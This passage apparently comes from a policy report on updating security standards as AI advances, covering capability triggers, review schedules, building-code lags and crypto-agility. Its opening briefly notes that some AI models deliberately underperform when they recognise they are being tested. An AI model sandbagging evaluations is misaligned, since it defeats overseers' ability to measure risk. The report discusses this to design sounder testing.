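Anyone who would lose money when a trigger fires has a reason to keep the test result low. The bank could have its testers use last year's cloning software. An AI company could conceal its progress or, as Mehta warns, race to cross a milestone before the rules tighten. Even an honest company may get a misleading result, because some models can deliberately do worse when they recognise that they are being tested.

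Mehta would allow outside audits, penalise misreporting and give more weight to tests by independent testers with good access. In the provisional scheme, an hour of testing by someone who can examine a model's internals counts five times as much as an hour by someone who can only send it questions. The exact ratio is a guess, but a standard should at least require testers to state what access they had, because those who report no dangerous capability may have lacked the access needed to find one.

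Published measurements also arrive late. METR's time-horizon page covers public models, but METR skips some releases, and each evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so the most capable model may have no public score. For a bank whose attackers rely on public tools, an internal model that crosses the level is an early warning. For a protection that a government might try to break, the warning may come too late, because spies might steal the model or build one like it.

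Outsiders can learn something about these models without learning how they work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them relied on redacted material. A trigger would need even less disclosure, because an independent evaluator would only have to report whether and when a model crossed a stated level. Owners of standards could act on that report, though they would have to trust the evaluator because they could not check the reasons behind it.

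### Levels that tighten when progress speeds up

A standard can include the formula as well as the number it gives today. If the doubling time then falls from four months to 3.6, the level for a 24-month response drops from 1.6 hours to one hour without a committee having to amend the standard.

Mehta proposes something similar for AI companies, borrowed from banking. International bank rules let regulators demand larger capital reserves when lending grows unusually fast compared with the economy. Mehta's Capability Surge Index would do the same for AI safeguards. Each model at the biggest developers is scored by multiplying together its effective training compute, its autonomy, and its reach into other systems. The index combines the growth rate of the total score with recent test results and any dangerous-capability thresholds that models have crossed. When the index rises, officials must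 respond publicly, but they decide how much to tighten the rules.

Mehta's index scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems so far. If every company's models became more autonomous together, those scores might not change, and the index would then rise only if its other inputs did. Its designers would need to fix this flaw in a pilot. Mehta also concedes that much of the data needed to measure risk across the industry does not exist yet. A single standard can use a simpler measure, such as a doubling time that its owner recalculates after every round of tests.

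When a response takes a long time, the trigger level is very sensitive to the estimated doubling time. Moving from a seven-month doubling time to 3.6 months cuts the level for a 24-month response by a factor of nine, so one odd result could change it greatly. A sensible rule is to tighten the level automatically once two independent estimates agree, and to loosen it only at a scheduled review. Mehta would relax requirements more readily in calm periods, arguing that rules which never loosen may not survive a change of government. That concern is reasonable for a national law, but less so for a bank's rule about telephone transfers.

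If AI keeps speeding up AI research, the doubling time will become even shorter than the latest one measured. If it falls to two months, a trigger that has to give 24 months' warning of the 100-hour level would have to be set at a minute and a half, which AI passed years ago. No trigger level can then give the owner enough warning, so the owner has to start replacing the protection now and find a way to do it in much less than two years.

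## Setting review intervals and dealing with what is already in use

Scheduled reviews can catch problems that no trigger measures, but only if they happen often enough and somebody acts on the findings. US building codes show how long it can take to revise a standard and then adopt the revision. New editions have come out every three years since 2000, and public records show which edition each state uses.

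### How a building code changes

The United States has no single national building code. The Congressional Research Service's *Building Codes, Standards, and Regulations* (2025) explains that states, cities and tribes usually adopt model codes. The most common ones come from the International Code Council, an independent association. A state can adopt a model code whole, amend it or ignore it.

Anyone can propose a change to a model code. Committees hold public hearings on the proposals, and government officials have most of the influence in the final online vote. For the 2027 edition, the council began dropping any proposal that loses at both committee hearings and at a later public hearing, according to *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026) from NAHB, the US home builders' trade association.

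Much of the engineering comes from other documents with their own revision schedules. According to the International Code Council, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) revises its standard on wind, flood, earthquake and other loads every six years. Earthquake maps can go longer between updates. The US Geological Survey's *2023 50-State Long-term National Seismic Hazard Model* replaced models from 2018 for the mainland, 2007 for Alaska and 2001 for Hawaii.

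Good evidence can come too late for an edition if these schedules don't line up. In May 2023 ASCE finished rewriting its flood rules to cover land with a one in 500 chance of flooding in any year. The previous limit for most buildings was one in 100. The 2024 building code had already adopted the older version, so the rewrite had to wait for the 2027 edition, as STRUCTURE magazine's *FAQ on SEI Standards* explains. Home builders opposed the change. One committee voted to keep a companion flood standard out of the code for houses, but a coalition of engineers, floodplain managers and environmentalists overturned that vote in 2026, according to ASFPM's *ASCE 24-24 to be Included in the 2027 Edition*. *September 2026 Message from Managing Director Jennifer Goupil* (Goupil, 2026) confirms that the new rules are in the 2027 codes. That is more than three years after the engineers finished them,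 and states have yet to adopt the edition.

The rewrite also requires designers of coastal buildings to allow for at least 50 years of sea-level rise, but at the historical rate. ENR reports that this was a compromise, since current projections show the sea could rise faster. A capability trigger based on an outdated doubling time has the same weakness.

The International Code Council's *CP#28-05* (2005) sets out two faster routes for urgent problems. The council's board can adopt an emergency amendment by a two-thirds vote if there is an immediate threat to health and safety. Anyone can also propose an interim amendment, for example to deal with a previously unknown hazard. The two committee ballots, public comment period and delay before an interim amendment takes effect last at least four months in total. Screening can add another 45 days, and the proposal then waits for the next council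 meeting.

Neither kind of amendment applies retroactively, and an emergency amendment takes effect locally only once a state or city puts it in its own code. But an interim amendment automatically becomes a proposal in the next regular cycle, a feature well worth copying because it ensures that a hurried fix gets a full examination later.

### Waiting for the states

By April 2026, only eight states used the 2024 edition of the International Building Code statewide, according to the International Code Council's chart (MiTek, *Master I Code Adoption Chart*, 2026).

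| Edition in use statewide | States |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 |
| 2021 | 26 |
| 2018 | 6 |
| 2015 | 1 |
| 2012 | 2 |
| No single statewide edition | 7 |

Texas was one of the two states using the 2012 edition. Its 2024 codes for houses, mechanical systems and fuel gas were due to take effect in September 2026. Federal rules now require refrigerants that the 2021 mechanical code doesn't address, and the International Code Council's *Texas strengthens building safety and resilience by adopting 2024 International Codes* cites this as the reason for choosing the newer mechanical code.

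The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) counts a jurisdiction as up to date on natural hazards if it uses one of the latest two editions of the model building codes without weakening the relevant parts. In the first quarter of fiscal 2025, 35 percent of hazard-prone jurisdictions, with 55 percent of the population, met this standard, according to FEMA's *Building Code Adoption Tracking*. By the third quarter, the figures had fallen to 21 percent and 38 percent, according to ASFPM's *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking Fact Sheets Released* (2025). This is probably because the 2018 edition stopped counting, as FEMA accepts only the 2021 and 2024 editions in its *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking Overview* (2025). If so, many jurisdictions became outdated even though their codes had not changed.

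States hesitate to update building codes partly because officials worry that new standards will raise building costs. In Scientific American's *Most States Are Failing on Building Codes, FEMA Says*, a vice president of the International Code Council adds that some groups want codes to stay the same, while few members of the public push for updates. Security standards probably also get little public pressure for updates, since customers rarely ask which version of a standard their bank follows.

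### California's freeze

A legislature can also stop the cycle. California's AB 130 bars new state and local building standards for homes from 1 October 2025 to 1 June 2031, according to the California Building Standards Commission's *BSC Bulletin 25-03* (2025). IBHS's *Virginia edges Florida for first, Louisiana climbs three spots, Mississippi most improved* (2024) reports that North Carolina had already passed a moratorium lasting until at least 2031.

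California's law has exceptions for emergencies and for protecting homes against wildfire. Cities and counties can also keep stricter rules that were in force on 30 September 2025, or change their codes to match a general plan approved by 10 June 2025, as Best Best & Krieger's *AB 130 and SB 131 Include Updates to Major California Housing Laws* explains. Unless an exception applies, the new flood rules cannot take effect for new homes in California before June 2031.

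Supporters of California's building code freeze wanted to make housing cheaper and help people rebuild after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. NAHB's *California Tackles Housing Costs with Building Code Freeze, Permitting Reforms* (2025) cites a local report that the authorities had issued fewer than 100 rebuilding permits from more than 1,200 applications. A freeze lets builders reuse a design without checking it against new rules, though the authorities still have to process the applications.

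Opponents were mainly worried about climate policy. Canary Media reports that 74 local governments had adopted codes that encouraged or required all-electric new buildings, and that San Francisco hurried to extend its rules to major renovations before the deadline. One campaigner hoped that climate change might qualify as an emergency.

The savings from freezing safety rules may be small. Most rules for floods and other hazards add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of a new home, according to NPR's *Trump administration drops work on stronger building codes for disasters*. That figure excludes the costs of energy rules and other requirements, so it isn't enough to judge whether the whole freeze is worthwhile.

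A freeze of five years and eight months on housing standards is probably safe if the hazards change slowly, but it is probably too long for a standard that AI could break. A capability that doubled every four months would double 17 times before the freeze ended. Anyone who freezes such a standard should at least let a failed test reopen it automatically, because an emergency exception is useful only if officials agree there is an emergency.

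### How old an assumption can get

Just before a new edition takes effect, people still rely on the evidence behind the old one. In the worst case, that evidence is as old as

review interval + adoption lag.

With a review every three years and two years for adoption, the evidence behind a standard can be five years old. If AI's abilities double every four months, which is close to METR's recent estimates, they double 15 times in five years, a factor of about 33,000. No one should expect the trend to hold that precisely, but a committee can't sensibly promise that an assumption will still hold after such a change. The delay is often longer than five years, because evidence can already be several years old when an edition comes out, as it was for the flood rules.

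The same calculation gives the longest safe review interval. Suppose the bank's testers find that synthetic voices pass the voice check once in 3,200 attempts, and that the check stops being acceptable at one in 100. The rate would reach that limit after five doublings. Migration takes 18 months, so the longest the bank can wait before its next review is the time those five doublings take, minus 18 months.

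| The pass rate doubles every | Five doublings take | Longest wait for the next review |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 35 months | 17 months |
| 6 months | 30 months | 12 months |
| 4 months | 20 months | 2 months |
| 3.6 months | 18 months | None |

In the last row, the bank has to start migrating at once. More frequent reviews wouldn't help, because the migration itself takes all the available time. The wait also shrinks as the rate rises, so each review should schedule the next one based on the latest result rather than the calendar.

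A fixed review cycle makes rules predictable for companies and gives outsiders a regular chance to point out mistakes. It suits definitions, record-keeping and other parts of a standard that AI progress affects slowly. The standard needs an off-cycle revision when testers can no longer show that an assumption holds, or when the trend would reach the level that breaks the assumption before users get the next scheduled edition. The bank can check the second condition with the same arithmetic, so it doesn't have to wait for an attack.

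### Reviews in the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission a series of dates:

- every year, it must assess whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices
- by August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether to add new high-risk areas, widen the transparency rules or improve supervision
- by August 2029, and every four years after that, it must evaluate the whole Act
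- by August 2031, it must assess enforcement.

Four years is 12 doublings at the four-month rate, and any amendment would then have to pass through the EU's legislative process. Only the yearly assessment comes close to keeping pace with AI. The Commission can itself amend the high-risk list, but changing the bans requires new legislation.

The annual duty is also limited to assessing the lists and sending the findings to the European Parliament and the Council. If the Commission finds a serious gap and proposes nothing, the Act stays the same. Schrepel's criticism of optional wording also applies to the full evaluation, which must come with a proposed amendment only "where appropriate".

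A more promising clause in the EU AI Act requires the Commission's AI Office to develop a method for judging risk levels to guide the reviews. Agreeing on a method in advance makes it harder to pick evidence that fits a conclusion already reached, although someone still has to collect the evidence.

### Five programmes out of 32

US regulators have often promised to re-examine old rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, reviewed the results of 32 such initiatives. They found only five cases of "planned adaptation", in which a programme commits in advance to re-evaluating a policy and makes a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the re-evaluation. The five covered air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

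For more than half of the 32 programmes, the researchers couldn't confirm both that the programme had happened and that it had changed anything substantial. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some other programmes changed rules without gathering evidence about the rules' effects. By contrast, the highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but the staff McCray and colleagues interviewed didn't know of any rule that had changed as a result.

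The survey is old and drew many of its cases from suggestions by lawyers and officials, so five out of 32 is not a success rate for US regulation in general. Ordinary practice was probably worse, because the researchers were looking for promising examples.

The best-developed programme sets limits on six common air pollutants. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review each limit every five years. The EPA has often been late, and several reviews began only after opponents sued and a court ordered the agency to proceed. Even so, the reviews changed many of the limits, tightening some and relaxing others. They also changed which airborne particles the agency measures. It first regulated the total amount of particles, then those smaller than 10 micrometres, and later those smaller than 2.5, as studies linked the smaller ones more strongly to illness.

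That evidence came from a ten-year research effort that Congress funded to inform the coming reviews of the particle limit. McCray and colleagues argue that treating a rule as final discourages such work, because nobody wants to fund studies of a settled question. A published review date can therefore improve the evidence as well as prompt a decision.

In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide on the rule. US air accident investigators used to belong to the Department of Transportation. After cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners in 1974, critics accused the aircraft's maker, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the investigators' recommendations. Congress then made the investigators independent. Authorities have since carried out more than 80 percent of the investigators' recommendations.

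Agencies rarely ask for scheduled reviews of their rules. Officials worry that companies won't comply with a rule that may soon change, that revising it will look like weakness, and that the agency can't afford the work. Companies may prefer a stable but poor rule to a better one that keeps changing. In the most prominent cases, the pressure for review came from outside the agency, often from Congress. A bank's regulator should therefore write the review duty into its rules rather than wait for the bank to volunteer.

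### Making a review count

The air pollution programme shows why a deadline should be legally binding. The EPA missed its dates, but outsiders had grounds to sue because the deadlines were set in law. They would have much weaker grounds to sue over a promise to review a standard "regularly".

Reviewers need evidence before they meet, and someone usually has to be paid to collect it. After Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, a FEMA team inspected the damaged homes and found that many builders had attached roofs with only nails, and that metal brackets could have made a huge difference. Florida drew on the findings for a much tougher code in 2001, which cut wind losses by 72 percent over ten years, according to a study cited by NPR. In 2025, however, FEMA withdrew from work on the model codes and took its name off proposals its experts had already submitted. The council's reviews continue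 on schedule, but with less help from an agency that had supplied evidence for 25 years.

A review also needs a default outcome, which the air pollution programme lacks. If the EPA does nothing, the old limit stays, so anyone who benefits from it has a reason to favour delay. Even a lawsuit usually produces only a review, months or years later.

The bank could combine all three features. Its outside testers would report thirty days before each review, and the committee would have to publish a decision within two weeks of meeting. If the committee missed that deadline, or if the testers hadn't reported, the approval of voice-only transfers would end, but the bank would still have to identify callers. To keep the voice check, the committee would have to vote for it and give reasons.

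### What happens to existing buildings

Even with a perfect review process, most of what is already in use would stay exempt from a new code until the owner makes a major change. US flood rules define a major change by its cost, in what is often called the 50 percent rule. In places that take part in the national flood insurance programme, the owner of a building in a mapped flood zone must bring it up to the current flood rules if repairs or improvements cost at least half of the building's market value. If a house is worth $200,000 without its land, $100,000 of flood repairs would trigger the rule, and the owner might have to raise the whole house.

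Under this approach, owners face the cost when they are already paying for building work. It also gives them a reason to underestimate the bill or split the work into smaller projects. A house that nobody renovates can keep its old floor level indefinitely, no matter how much the flood risk rises.

### Los Angeles's soft-storey buildings

Many older apartment blocks in Los Angeles have parking spaces on the ground floor, with few walls to hold up the homes above. Engineers call this a soft storey, and such buildings have collapsed in past earthquakes. According to the *Soft Story Retrofit Program*, from the city's building department (LADBS), the mandatory strengthening programme covers wood-framed buildings that have at least two storeys and an open ground floor and were built under pre-1978 codes. It exempts residential buildings with three or fewer units.

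In 2016 Los Angeles listed about 13,500 buildings with soft first stories (Fraijo and Emmen, *City of Los Angeles Releases List of 13500 Soft First Story Buildings*, 2016). The building department sent orders in stages, starting with larger apartment buildings. Owners had two years from the order to submit plans, three and a half to get a permit and seven to finish the work. By February 2024 the list had shrunk to 12,347 buildings, and LADBS's *Soft Story Retrofit Program Status* (2024) gives the progress at each stage.

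| Stage | Buildings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plans submitted | 11,779 | 95% |
| Permit issued | 10,970 | 89% |
| Work completed | 9,377 | 76% |

The figures may understate the work done. *Los Angeles’ building earthquake retrofit data have been outdated for years* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that several owners said the city's data listed their buildings as unfinished after they had strengthened them. Some owners may also have had time left, since each deadline ran from the date of the order. The programme was a considerable success, but by these figures it took about eight years to get three-quarters of the way through a list of one easily recognised type of building.

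Intermediate deadlines probably helped, because the city could see who had fallen behind years before the final date. LADBS's *Soft-Story Retrofit Program* notes that owners can also apply to the city's housing department to recover costs. Tenants gain much of the safety while the landlord pays for the work. Landlords will resist if they bear the whole cost, but some tenants may have to leave if all of it is passed on to them. A bank has a related problem when it retires voice checks, because customers without a suitable phone would have to buy one to use the app. The bank could pay for a separate security device for them.

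Harder work takes longer, and Los Angeles allows 25 years to upgrade older concrete buildings that may not bend safely in an earthquake. The city identified 21 possible examples among its own buildings in 2019 and sought consultants for the first step, a checklist for each building. The Los Angeles City Administrative Officer reports that no consultant offered to do it, so the city's engineers did the work and didn't finish that step's review until 2023. In nearby Culver City, the city's *Seismic Retrofit Program* reports that owners had completed 58 soft-storey retrofits by January 2026, out of 462 buildings notified, 68 of which were exempt. Upgrades can't be finished on time without enough people qualified to do them, so a regulator should check how many are available before setting a deadline.

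### Exempt, upgrade at renewal, or replace

The owner of a digital standard has the same options. The bank could let existing customers keep the voice check and enrol only new ones in the app. It could move each customer to the app when their bank card expires, or set a date after which nobody can use voice alone.

Whichever it chooses, the bank should first stop enrolling people in the old method, because it will have to move every new voice customer later. FINRA also stopped new enrollments before retiring its text-message and voice logins.

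Upgrading at renewal is cheap, but it is only as fast as the replacement cycle. Suppose cards last five years and expire evenly over that time. After two years, 60 percent of customers would still be using voice checks. If the planning date is two years away, renewal alone is too slow, and the bank has to force the change for the rest. The problem is worse for passports and other identity documents that last ten years. Renewal is enough only if every item in use will expire before the planning date.

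Exemption makes sense when the old items will soon disappear anyway, or when the bank can limit the damage from a failure. For example, it could let remaining voice customers hear their balance but not move money. Forced replacement suits everything else. Like Los Angeles, the bank can deal with the largest risks first, starting with customers who have high balances or transfer limits.

Seven years for the work would be far too long, however, because it allows 21 doublings at a four-month doubling time. The owner of a digital system, unlike the owner of an apartment block, can often change the software remotely, but enrolling customers and replacing equipment still take time.

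### Attackers look for what is left

Los Angeles reduced its risk with each building it strengthened. If the buildings are roughly alike, fixing 76 percent of them should prevent about 76 percent of the collapses in the next earthquake. The bank's risk may not fall as steadily, because thieves can choose their targets.

Suppose 10,000 customers use the voice check and thieves rob 1,000 of them a year. The bank then moves 7,600 customers to a method that the thieves can't defeat. If thieves can't tell who has moved, they will waste most of their attempts and rob about 240 customers a year. If they can tell, they may target only the 2,400 who remain and still rob 1,000 a year, which would raise each remaining customer's yearly risk from 10 percent to 42 percent.

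The last customers to move therefore need more protection than they had before the migration began, such as lower transfer limits and closer monitoring. They are also likely to include people who find new technology difficult, so leaving them until last without extra help may concentrate fraud on the bank's most vulnerable customers.

The bank should also keep secret which customers still use the old method. The Los Angeles Times published a map on which residents could look up their building's earthquake risk. That map helps tenants without raising the earthquake risk, but a similar map of the bank's voice customers would help thieves find them.

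## Making the failing part replaceable

The bank can shorten its eighteen-month migration by building its systems so that one method can replace another without a redesign. Cryptographers have the longest experience of this, and the NIST paper *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets out what they have learned. Barker and colleagues updated it in June 2026 without changing its definition of crypto-agility.

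### Twenty-three years to replace Triple DES

In 1977 the US government published its first encryption standard, DES. A DES key has 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys, and computers eventually became fast enough to try them all. In 1999 NIST introduced Triple DES, which runs DES three times with two or three keys, as a stopgap. Its stronger replacement, AES, followed in 2001, but NIST allowed new encryption with Triple DES until the end of 2023. Barker and colleagues put the whole move from Triple DES to AES at 23 years.

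SHA-1 is taking even longer to replace. It is a hash function, which condenses a document into a short fingerprint for a digital signature to cover. The signature is trustworthy only if nobody can produce two documents with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers expected that to take about 2^80 operations, but in 2005 researchers found a way to do it with fewer. The next year NIST urged federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. It now recommends phasing out SHA-1 completely by the end of 2030, 25 years after the discovery.

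A better algorithm was available for most of both periods, but removing the old one was slow. Server operators hesitate to switch off an algorithm because some customers' software may support no other, and they rarely know exactly who has switched. Some equipment, such as remote sensors and satellites, is also hard to reach. Certificate issuers' own certificates often last for decades, and software that stops accepting the algorithm behind one of them also rejects every certificate that depends on it.

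Barker and colleagues note that algorithms rarely fail without warning, which is why these delays did less damage than they might have. The unpublished AI findings behind the official warnings of December 2026 are a reason not to count on advance notice in future.

### How two programs agree on an algorithm

The bank's app approves payments by signing them with a key on the customer's phone. If each approval includes a short code that identifies the signing algorithm, the bank can add an algorithm by assigning it a new code. Without that code, the bank's server has to infer the algorithm from the version number of the whole protocol, the set of rules that the app and the server follow. Adding an algorithm then requires a new version of the protocol, which usually takes a standards body a lot of work.

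A code can identify one algorithm or a complete set, called a cipher suite. Suites make it harder to leave something out, but their number grows quickly. Four encryption methods, three ways of agreeing on a key and five signature algorithms need 12 separate codes, or 60 suites if every combination is useful.

Two programs can communicate only if they share an algorithm, so a protocol's designers usually list some algorithms that every program must support. Barker and colleagues recommend keeping that list in a separate document, so that a standards body can change it without revising the protocol. They also advise adding a replacement well before the old algorithm fails. The email security standard S/MIME added support for AES in 2004 and made it compulsory in 2010, which gave software makers six years to prepare.

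The app then sends the server a list of the algorithms it supports, in order of preference, and the server picks the best one that its own policy allows. Customers with new phones can start using a new algorithm at once, while those with older phones keep using the old one.

Negotiation also makes downgrade attacks possible. Someone who can alter messages between the app and the server could remove the strong algorithms from the list, so that each side believes the other supports only a weak one. To prevent this, both sides confirm that they saw the same negotiation and disconnect if they didn't. But the confirmation also uses an algorithm. If the protocol permits only one algorithm for this and it fails, an attacker can forge the confirmation and influence the choice of everything else. Designers therefore have to make the confirmation algorithm replaceable too, and at least as strong as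 the ones it protects.

A hybrid uses two algorithms together, so an attacker must break both. Many designers want to combine a traditional public-key algorithm with a new one that should resist quantum computers. The traditional one has had decades of testing, which helps if the new one turns out to have a flaw. But a hybrid adds complexity and may require a second migration later to remove the traditional algorithm.

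A hybrid, which requires signatures from two algorithms, gives much better protection than a system that accepts either one. Suppose each of the bank's two signature algorithms has an independent 10 percent chance of failing during the planning period. If the server accepts an approval signed with either, a thief needs to break only one, and the chance of exposure is 19 percent. If every approval needs both signatures, the chance is 1 percent. Adding a second algorithm as an option therefore makes the bank less safe until it switches the first one off, although it makes the switch much quicker.

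### Getting rid of the old algorithm

The bank can switch off the old algorithm with more confidence if it knows who still uses it. S/MIME programs can tell each other which algorithms they accept, so a sender can see when every recipient is ready for the new one. The bank could count approvals by algorithm on its server and individually contact the last few hundred customers who still use the old one.

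Replacing an algorithm also means dealing with old records. A sensible policy blocks new encryption with Triple DES but still lets staff decrypt old files until someone re-encrypts them. Old signed contracts need similar treatment, because a genuine signature from 2004 becomes harder to distinguish from a forgery as the algorithm weakens.

Counting alone doesn't remove an old method. The cipher RC4 stayed in web browsers until an engineer, Andrei Popov, led a campaign against it, which Barker and colleagues give as an example of the "social pressure" that a transition often needs. Browsers have also displayed warnings on sites that use disallowed algorithms, which embarrasses the owners into updating. For Triple DES, NIST set a date for ending its use. In each case, somebody with enough influence had to discourage or forbid the old method, and a standard can name that person or body in advance.

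### Web certificates that last 47 days

Expiry dates can automate some of this replacement. A web certificate is a signed file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real site, and browsers reject certificates that have expired. If every issuer adopts a new algorithm on the same day, the last certificate using the old one will expire within the maximum lifetime allowed for a certificate.

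In April 2025 a group of certificate issuers and browser makers voted to cut that lifetime from 398 days to 47 (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). Twenty-five issuers and all four browser makers (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) voted in favour, and five issuers abstained. DigiCert, a certificate issuer, lists the steps in the reduction. The last column below is a calculation that assumes every certificate runs for the full term and that expiry dates are evenly spread.

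| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Old certificates still valid 30 days after issuers switch algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 92% |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 85% |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 70% |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 36% |

Faster replacement of algorithms was only one reason for shortening certificate lifetimes. A certificate describes a site on the day of issue, and the longer it lasts, the more likely it is that the domain has changed hands or that somebody else has obtained the key. Issuers also make mistakes, which do less harm if the certificate soon expires. They can revoke a bad certificate at any time, but they sometimes do so late, and browsers have to check a certificate's status with another service, which is slow and doesn't always work. By contrast, browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably.

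The forum's rules already required issuers to revoke certificates within 24 hours in some circumstances. Website owners should therefore have been able to install a new one within a day, but many could not. A 47-day limit on certificate lifetimes makes them practise replacing certificates regularly.

Operators' main complaint is the extra work. Akamai, which sells services to website owners, estimates that moving from yearly renewal to a 47-day lifetime multiplies the workload by nine, and warns of outages at organisations that track certificates in spreadsheets. These are strong reasons not to make people renew certificates by hand every few weeks, but only weak reasons to oppose the limit, because software can do the renewals. If the software renews every 30 days, staff have 17 days to fix a failed renewal before the certificate expires.

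The phased schedule gives operators time to install that software, and the forum can change the later steps if they cause trouble. *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days* (Davidson, 2025) describes a "hotly contested" debate in which issuers and their customers won changes before the vote. Ristić (2025) saw little resistance from issuers by the end and attributes the outcome largely to Apple. When issuers refused to shorten lifetimes voluntarily in 2020, Apple imposed the 398-day limit on its own, and issuers had to comply because so many people use Apple devices.

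Short lifetimes don't protect a message that an attacker has already recorded. They also don't apply to the issuers' own long-lived certificates, which somebody has to withdraw deliberately. In May 2026, 21 years after researchers weakened SHA-1, the forum's email rules ended the remaining uses of SHA-1 signatures in certificates and required the revocation of any unexpired issuing certificate that contained one.

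### Rehearsing with the internet's root key

Computers look up web addresses in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. Digital signatures protect many of the answers from forgery, and the chain of signatures starts with a single root key. Machines called validating resolvers check the signatures, and each holds a copy of the root key's public half. If a resolver misses a key change, its users can't reach websites. Internet providers and companies around the world run these machines, and ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, can't update the machines for them.

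ICANN first changed the root key in October 2018, eight years after introducing it. It had planned to do so a year earlier, but postponed the change when data suggested that some resolvers didn't have the new key (Wessels and Arends, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, 2026). ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reports minimal disruption, far below the level at which the technical community had agreed to reverse the change. Agreeing on that level beforehand was wise, because it is hard to judge calmly during an outage how much disruption is too much.

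ICANN then planned to change the key every three years, but the next change came after eight. The pandemic interrupted the in-person ceremonies at which staff handle the key. In 2023 staff generated a new key but had to abandon it because the manufacturer of the hardware that stored it was ending support. They generated another in 2024, published it in January 2025 and put it into service on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, although it was looking into reports of problems on some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026).

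Before the change, two ways of measuring readiness had produced very different results. Among resolvers that report which keys they trust, more than 95 percent had the new one. *Rolling the root key* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes a test that ran in users' browsers. In April 2026, slightly fewer than half of the users whose resolvers seemed to support the test appeared to be ready. APNIC doubted this result because the test depended on an error message that can have several causes. October's smooth change suggests that APNIC was right, because an outage affecting half of those users would have been obvious.

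The reporting method is also limited because it counts machines rather than the people who depend on them, and it omits machines that don't report. Branscombe (2026) warned in *Key change* that AI-written software with its own DNS settings might miss the new key. About 3.5 percent of reporting resolvers still hold the first root key, which ICANN revoked in 2019.

In *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, IANA, the ICANN department that manages the key, again plans to replace it every three years, partly to exercise software and procedures regularly. Each new key will spend about two years on standby, already published and trusted by most resolvers, before it goes into service. If the current key fails suddenly, the standby can replace it early. A bank could similarly enroll customers in its fallback while the main check still works, and require everybody to use the fallback for one day each year.

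A rehearsal tests only the parts it changes. Both root-key changes kept the same type of algorithm, so they did not rehearse replacing it, which ICANN is now planning to do. ICANN (2026) received 12 comments on its proposal, and one of the main concerns was that the proposal had no defined criteria for adjusting the schedule. The 2018 change had a threshold for reversal, and the new plan needs something similar.

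### What replaceability costs

Every additional algorithm is more code to test, and attackers look for mistakes in code that is rarely used. In comments on a draft of the NIST paper, the telecoms company Ericsson (2025) pointed out that some official US sets of algorithms minimise choice to keep systems simple. It added that many systems designed for agility never receive updates, or have to remain compatible with outdated equipment, so the added complexity brings no benefit.

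Barker and colleagues accept that agility increases complexity and can create new ways to attack a system. They advise avoiding needless options, reviewing which ones people use and removing the rest. For most standards, one current method and one tested replacement are probably enough, with a third only while users move between them.

Hardware is harder to update than software. Nobody can change the functions built into an ordinary chip after it leaves the factory, and a device's start-up code often contains a signature check that is just as permanent. In 2000 NIST approved RSA signatures with keys of at least 1,024 bits, and in 2013 it raised the minimum to 2,048. Owners had to replace devices that had a fixed 1,024-bit key. If a part can't be updated, its designer should choose the most conservative algorithm available, strong enough for the device's whole life. If altering an old system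 seems too risky, its owner can put a separate device in front of it to handle the encryption.

Designers also need to leave room for a larger replacement. A 3,072-bit RSA signature is 384 bytes, while a comparable signature from ML-DSA, one of the new quantum-resistant algorithms, is 2,420. A message format that reserves 512 bytes for the signature could not fit the replacement, even if it had a valid algorithm code.

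Algorithms can also share a weakness, like the bank's voice and face checks. An early hybrid in web encryption combined SHA-1 with an older hash function, MD5. The two have similar designs, and researchers later found matching fingerprints for both, although that didn't break this use. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), a publication list last updated in August 2026, includes three finished standards for general use. Two rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and one relies on hash functions. A mathematical advance against lattices could therefore break the only finished standard on that list for agreeing on keys, while the hash-based signatures stayed secure.

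### What carries over to other protections

Watermarks, identity checks and access rules can all borrow from this, even though none of them is an algorithm in the same sense.

| Practice | Watermarks | Identity checks | Access rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the version | The detector reports which version of the mark it found | Each account shows which check the customer passed, and when | Each permission shows which vetting process and which test of the model it relied on |
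| Keep the approved methods in a separate list | The law requires an approved mark, and a technical body maintains the list | The rule requires verification, and the list says what counts | The rule requires vetting, and the list says which evidence is enough |
| Use two methods with different weaknesses | A hidden signal and a signed record of origin | A key on the phone and a visit to a branch | Vetting customers and monitoring what they do |
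| Measure remaining use | Count files and tools that use the old mark | Count accounts that rely on the old check | Count permissions that rest on the old test |

Version records take little effort to keep and help most after a failure. Suppose criminals learn to defeat one version of a face check, and 1,200 of the bank's 10,000 customers enrolled with it. If the bank recorded which version each customer used, it can recheck only those 1,200 instead of all 10,000.

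Two methods add security only if the bank requires both, as with hybrid signatures, but then honest customers have to pass both too. If each check wrongly rejects 2 percent of them, requiring both rejects up to 4 percent. The bank might therefore require both for large transfers and accept either one for checking a balance.

Short validity periods also work here where renewal is automatic. The app can renew its key every month without the customer noticing, but a face check every 47 days would annoy customers and might train them to show their faces to any app that prompts them.

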